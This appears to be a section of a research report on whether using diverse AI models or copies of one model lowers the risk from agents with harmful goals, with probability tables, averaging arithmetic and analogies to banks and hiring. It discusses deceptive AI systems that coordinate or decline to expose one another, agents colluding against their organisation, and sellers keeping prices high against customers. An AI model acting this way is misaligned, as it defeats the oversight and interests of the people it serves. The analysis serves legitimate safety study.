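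Hubinger and the critic also disagreed about early warnings. The critic argued that people could still expose a deceptive system that was too incompetent to hide its plans, and that similarity would mainly remove the chance of one AI exposing another. Hubinger replied that a joint attempt is harder to bungle, and that a system facing replacement has less reason to take risks if its successor will have the same goals. Part of the dispute was about definitions, because the critic counted deception found in a laboratory as a warning, while Hubinger counted only real harm by a model in use.

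Another participant supported the forecast with an analogy to military aircraft. Almost all First World War planes were biplanes and almost all Second World War planes were metal monoplanes, whichever country built them, because rivals soon abandon an inferior design. Others answered that vehicles vary enormously, and that the Manhattan Project developed two kinds of atomic bomb at once because nobody was sure which would work better. A rival in a hurry might also copy what makes a model capable and put less effort into what makes it aligned. Hubinger thought every developer would want an aligned system and would find an existing method the easiest way to get one.

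### The market in late 2026

The economic part of the forecast has held up better than the part about alignment. Few organisations train leading models, and many people use the same ones. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that ChatGPT had over 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September. If that is right, two of these sessions chosen at random are both on ChatGPT about 66% of the time.

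Other estimates are lower. Hale (2026) reported in June, in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, that more consumers were choosing Google's Gemini. At a share of 50%, two random sessions would both be on ChatGPT 25% of the time. Three months of growth is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the estimates, so they probably measure different things. ChatGPT also offers more than one model, so its share of sessions overstates the share of any single model.

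Software developers spread their use more widely across models, at least on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. According to its *State of AI 2026* (2026), the most-used model in the first week of December 2025 was Grok 4.1 Fast, with 12% of tokens (pieces of text), or 652 billion of 5.4 trillion. Between then and November 2026, the share of tokens sent by agents rose from 19% to 79%. Customers who want to switch between models have more reason to use OpenRouter, so its traffic is probably more varied than most.

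Hubinger's forecast that all systems will be aligned to about the same degree fits the evidence less well. Several developers compete at the top of the market, and Gray Swan found that their models cheat at very different rates. However, Hubinger was predicting the behaviour of more advanced systems with coherent goals, and a cheating rate doesn't reveal a model's goal.

### How many harmful agents it takes

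Suppose an organisation runs ten agents, each with a 10% chance of having a harmful goal. On average, one of the ten is harmful, whether they are copies or different models. What changes is the chance of having several at once:

| Harmful agents needed to do the harm | Ten copies | Partly shared risk | Ten independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% | 65% |
| 2 | 10% | 14% | 26% |
| 3 | 10% | 6.3% | 7.0% |
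| 4 | 10% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 10% | 5.0% | 0.16% |
| 6 | 10% | 5.0% | 0.015% |

The copies either all have the harmful goal or all lack it, so every entry for them is 10%. With independent agents, the chance that at least one is harmful is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. The chance that six or more are harmful is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{10-k} \approx 0.00015.$$

Diversity therefore makes a harmful majority hundreds of times less likely, but it makes harm much more likely if one harmful agent is enough to cause it. With 100 independent agents, at least one is almost certain to be harmful.

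In the middle column, shared training has a 5% chance of giving all ten agents the harmful goal. Otherwise, each agent acquires it independently with probability 1/19, which keeps each agent's overall chance at 10%. The organisation then has a 5% risk of a harmful majority, more than 300 times the risk if all ten acquired their goals independently, and a 45% risk of at least one harmful agent.

Diversity protects against a harmful majority only if each agent is more likely to be harmless than harmful, just as Condorcet's theorem favors majority voting only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If each agent had a 70% chance of a harmful goal, a group of copies would have a harmful majority 70% of the time, and a group of independent agents would have one 85% of the time.

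The figures for copies also assume that a harmful goal affects behaviour in every context. Copies could still fail together if it doesn't. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single hostile prompt or unusual case could make every agent built on the same base model fail at once, and that their agreement would then look like a sign of reliability.

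### Harm that grows faster or slower than the share of harmful agents

Many harms have no sharp threshold. Let $X$ be the share of agents with a harmful goal and $h(X)$ the harm they do, on a scale where $h(0)=0$ and $h(1)=1$. If each agent has a harmful goal with probability $p$, the average of $X$ is $p$ whether or not the agents' goals are independent.

Suppose first that $h$ is convex, meaning that each additional harmful agent does more damage than the one before. Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions, then gives the left half of

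$$h(p) \le \mathrm{E}[h(X)] \le p.$$

The right half holds because a convex curve lies on or below the straight line between its endpoints. Copies reach this upper limit, since either none or all of them are harmful. If $h$ is concave, so that the first harmful agents do most of the damage, both inequalities reverse and copies cause the least expected harm. For ten agents with $p = 0.1$:

| How harm grows | Expected harm, copies | Expected harm, independent agents |
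|---|---|---|
| With the square of the share (convex) | 0.10 | 0.019 |
| In proportion to the share | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With the square root of the share (concave) | 0.10 | 0.25 |

In the first row, expected harm equals $p^2+p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}$, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of votes from earlier in the report. Harm might grow this way when working agents can repair the damage from a few bad ones but not from many. The third row better fits leaking a secret, where the first leak causes most of the damage.

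Banks face a similar problem. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) studies how the mix of assets that is safest for one bank can be bad for the financial system. A bank that spreads its money over more assets is less likely to fail. But if many banks do this in similar ways, they are more likely to fail together, and the economic damage tends to grow faster than the number of failures.

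For example, suppose two assets have independent, normally distributed losses with an average of zero and the same spread, and a bank that holds only one of them fails 5% of the time. If two banks hold different assets, both fail 0.25% of the time. If each bank instead splits its money equally between the assets, each fails only 1% of the time, but they always fail together, so a double failure is four times as likely. Splitting the money still lowers the expected damage unless a double failure does more than about 13 times as much damage as a single one.

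A company that switches to the most trustworthy AI model reduces its own risk, but if every company makes the same choice, any harmful goal in that model affects them all. The model can still be the right choice for everyone if it is much safer than the alternatives. Banks face a similar problem when they all diversify in the same way, and Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage them to diversify differently from one another.

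Diversity sometimes changes only who suffers the harm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues this about firms that use algorithms to hire. With three candidates and two jobs, one candidate goes without a job whether the firms use the same ranking or different ones. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-third chance of being left out either way.

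Hedden and Raghavan also show that a shared algorithm can be more or less likely than different algorithms to exclude a whole social group, depending on its flaws. If every available algorithm puts some group last and there are too few jobs to reach those at the bottom, a shared one is certain to exclude a group, while different algorithms might leave every group with a chance. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but a combination of different ones still can. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm determines every outcome. The same could be true of a harmful goal, since a developer may reduce risk more by studying one model thoroughly than by studying ten briefly.

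### Averaging goals

The arithmetic so far treats each goal as either harmful or harmless. But some wrong goals differ from the intended goal by degrees, such as a preference for spending too much or too little on something. We can then write the goal of agent $i$ as

$$g_i = g^* + s + u_i,$$

where $g^*$ is the intended goal, $s$ is a deviation that all the agents share, and $u_i$ is the agent's private deviation. If the private deviations are independent, with mean zero and variance $v$, the squared distance between the average of $n$ goals and the intended goal is, on average,

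$$s^2+\frac{v}{n}.$$

Adding agents shrinks only the second term. Suppose a hospital wants to spend 30% of its budget on prevention, and four models would allocate 28%, 14%, 21% and 17%. Averaging cancels their disagreements, but the result is 20%, which is 10 points too low and further from the target than the best model's 28%. Copies of one model would also share $u_i$, so averaging them would remove neither kind of deviation.

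A market roughly averages its traders' decisions, because buying by some offsets selling by others. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) split each AI trader's order into a part that pushes the price towards an asset's true value and a remainder, then compared the remainders of seven language models in 64 market situations. Averaging an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance of the remainder only from 0.021 to 0.010, about as much as averaging two models with independent remainders. More capable pairs of models had more similar remainders, but sharing a provider made no clear difference.

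Ross and colleagues removed only each model's response to the gap between price and true value, so these remainders include sensible reactions to price trends or analysts' opinions as well as mistakes. Those reactions count as shared behaviour too. The study also measured the models' trading rather than their ultimate goals, so it supports the arithmetic of averaging more directly than any claim about goals.

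In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues gave copies of one model the same misleading commentary, claiming that the stated fair value was 25–30% too high. As AI traders replaced random ones, prices moved further from the true value, and with only AI traders the average error was five to seven times the baseline. With neutral commentary, the AI traders kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did. The shared deviation came from the misleading commentary in the traders' context, and each additional AI trader reinforced it.

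Pooling financial losses also averages them. In a model from *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a company needs $2,245 in reserve to cover one agent's recoverable losses at a 99% confidence level. With 256 independent agents, it needs $153 per agent, because unusually large losses by some coincide with small losses by others. If the agents share a base model, it needs $782 per agent, about five times as much. These modelled amounts exclude irreversible harm.

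### Dividing the work

Organisations usually divide work among agents instead of averaging their decisions. One agent might handle payments, another recruitment and another the company's servers. Each agent's individual deviation then affects its own tasks, and the recruitment agent does nothing to correct a bad payment.

If the four models in the hospital example each control one of four departments with equal budgets, the departments spend 28%, 14%, 21% and 17% on prevention. The hospital as a whole still spends 20%, but the department that spends 14% is 16 points short, and generous spending elsewhere may not help its patients. If harm grows with the square of each department's shortfall, the average harm is

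$$\frac{2^2+16^2+9^2+13^2}{4} = 127.5.$$

If the departments had all followed the average of 20%, the harm would have been $10^2 = 100$. The difference, 27.5, is the prediction diversity in the diversity prediction theorem. Dividing the work loses this benefit of averaging. In general, the expected harm is $s^2+v$ instead of $s^2+v/n$, however many different models the organisation uses.

When tasks are divided among agents and every task has to go well, using different models makes failure more likely. If a project has ten essential steps, each handled by a different agent with an independent 10% chance of a harmful goal, the chance that all ten agents are harmless is only 35%. For ten copies of one such agent, it is 90%. Using different models for different steps still limits how much of the organisation one wrong goal can affect, which is valuable if the organisation can survive losing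 a few steps but not all of them.

Hedden and Raghavan draw a similar distinction in hiring. If the available algorithms are about equally good, firms make better use of the information when each uses a different one than when all use the same one. But a single system that combines all the algorithms can do at least as well as using them separately, and often better. They are unsure whether firms could build such a system in practice.

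### Goals with no midpoint

Some goals can't be usefully averaged. If one CoinRun agent moves left toward the coin and another moves right toward the wall, the average of their moves is to stand still, which achieves neither goal. Compromise can work for a company's budget, but it makes little sense when the choice is between deleting a file and keeping it.

A vote can still settle such cases if enough agents have the intended goal, or if agents with wrong goals spread their votes over different options, as wrong answers are often spread in self-consistency. But in a yes-or-no vote, agents with different wrong goals may all vote the same way. For instance, they could all favour a proposal to give agents more money or computing power, because both are useful for almost any goal.

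Agents can also make a deal against the organisation's wishes. For instance, one that wants to spend more on advertising and another that wants to spend more on servers could support each other's proposals. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes agents that act alike by default from agents that act alike to coordinate, and argues that relying on different models to reduce risk overlooks strategic behaviour. In Lee's pricing experiment, for example, Gemini and Claude sellers acted together against their customers' interests, keeping prices higher than either did alone.

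For wrong goals to offset each other, an organisation therefore needs several things at once:

- **Different deviations.** The agents' goals must miss the intended goal in different directions, with little deviation in common. Buying from several companies doesn't guarantee this. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes, equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases often exist, but standard training often fails to produce them without deliberate effort.
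- **A joint decision.** Several agents must influence the same decision, through an average if the options have a meaningful midpoint and otherwise through a vote.
- **No agent with too much power.** One agent must not be able to do the harm alone, or have so much influence that the others can't outweigh it.
- **No deals at the organisation's expense.** The agents must not cooperate to pursue their different wrong goals.

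A company that gives each department a model from a different developer may meet the first condition, but it fails the second, so one department's wrong goal does not help correct another's.
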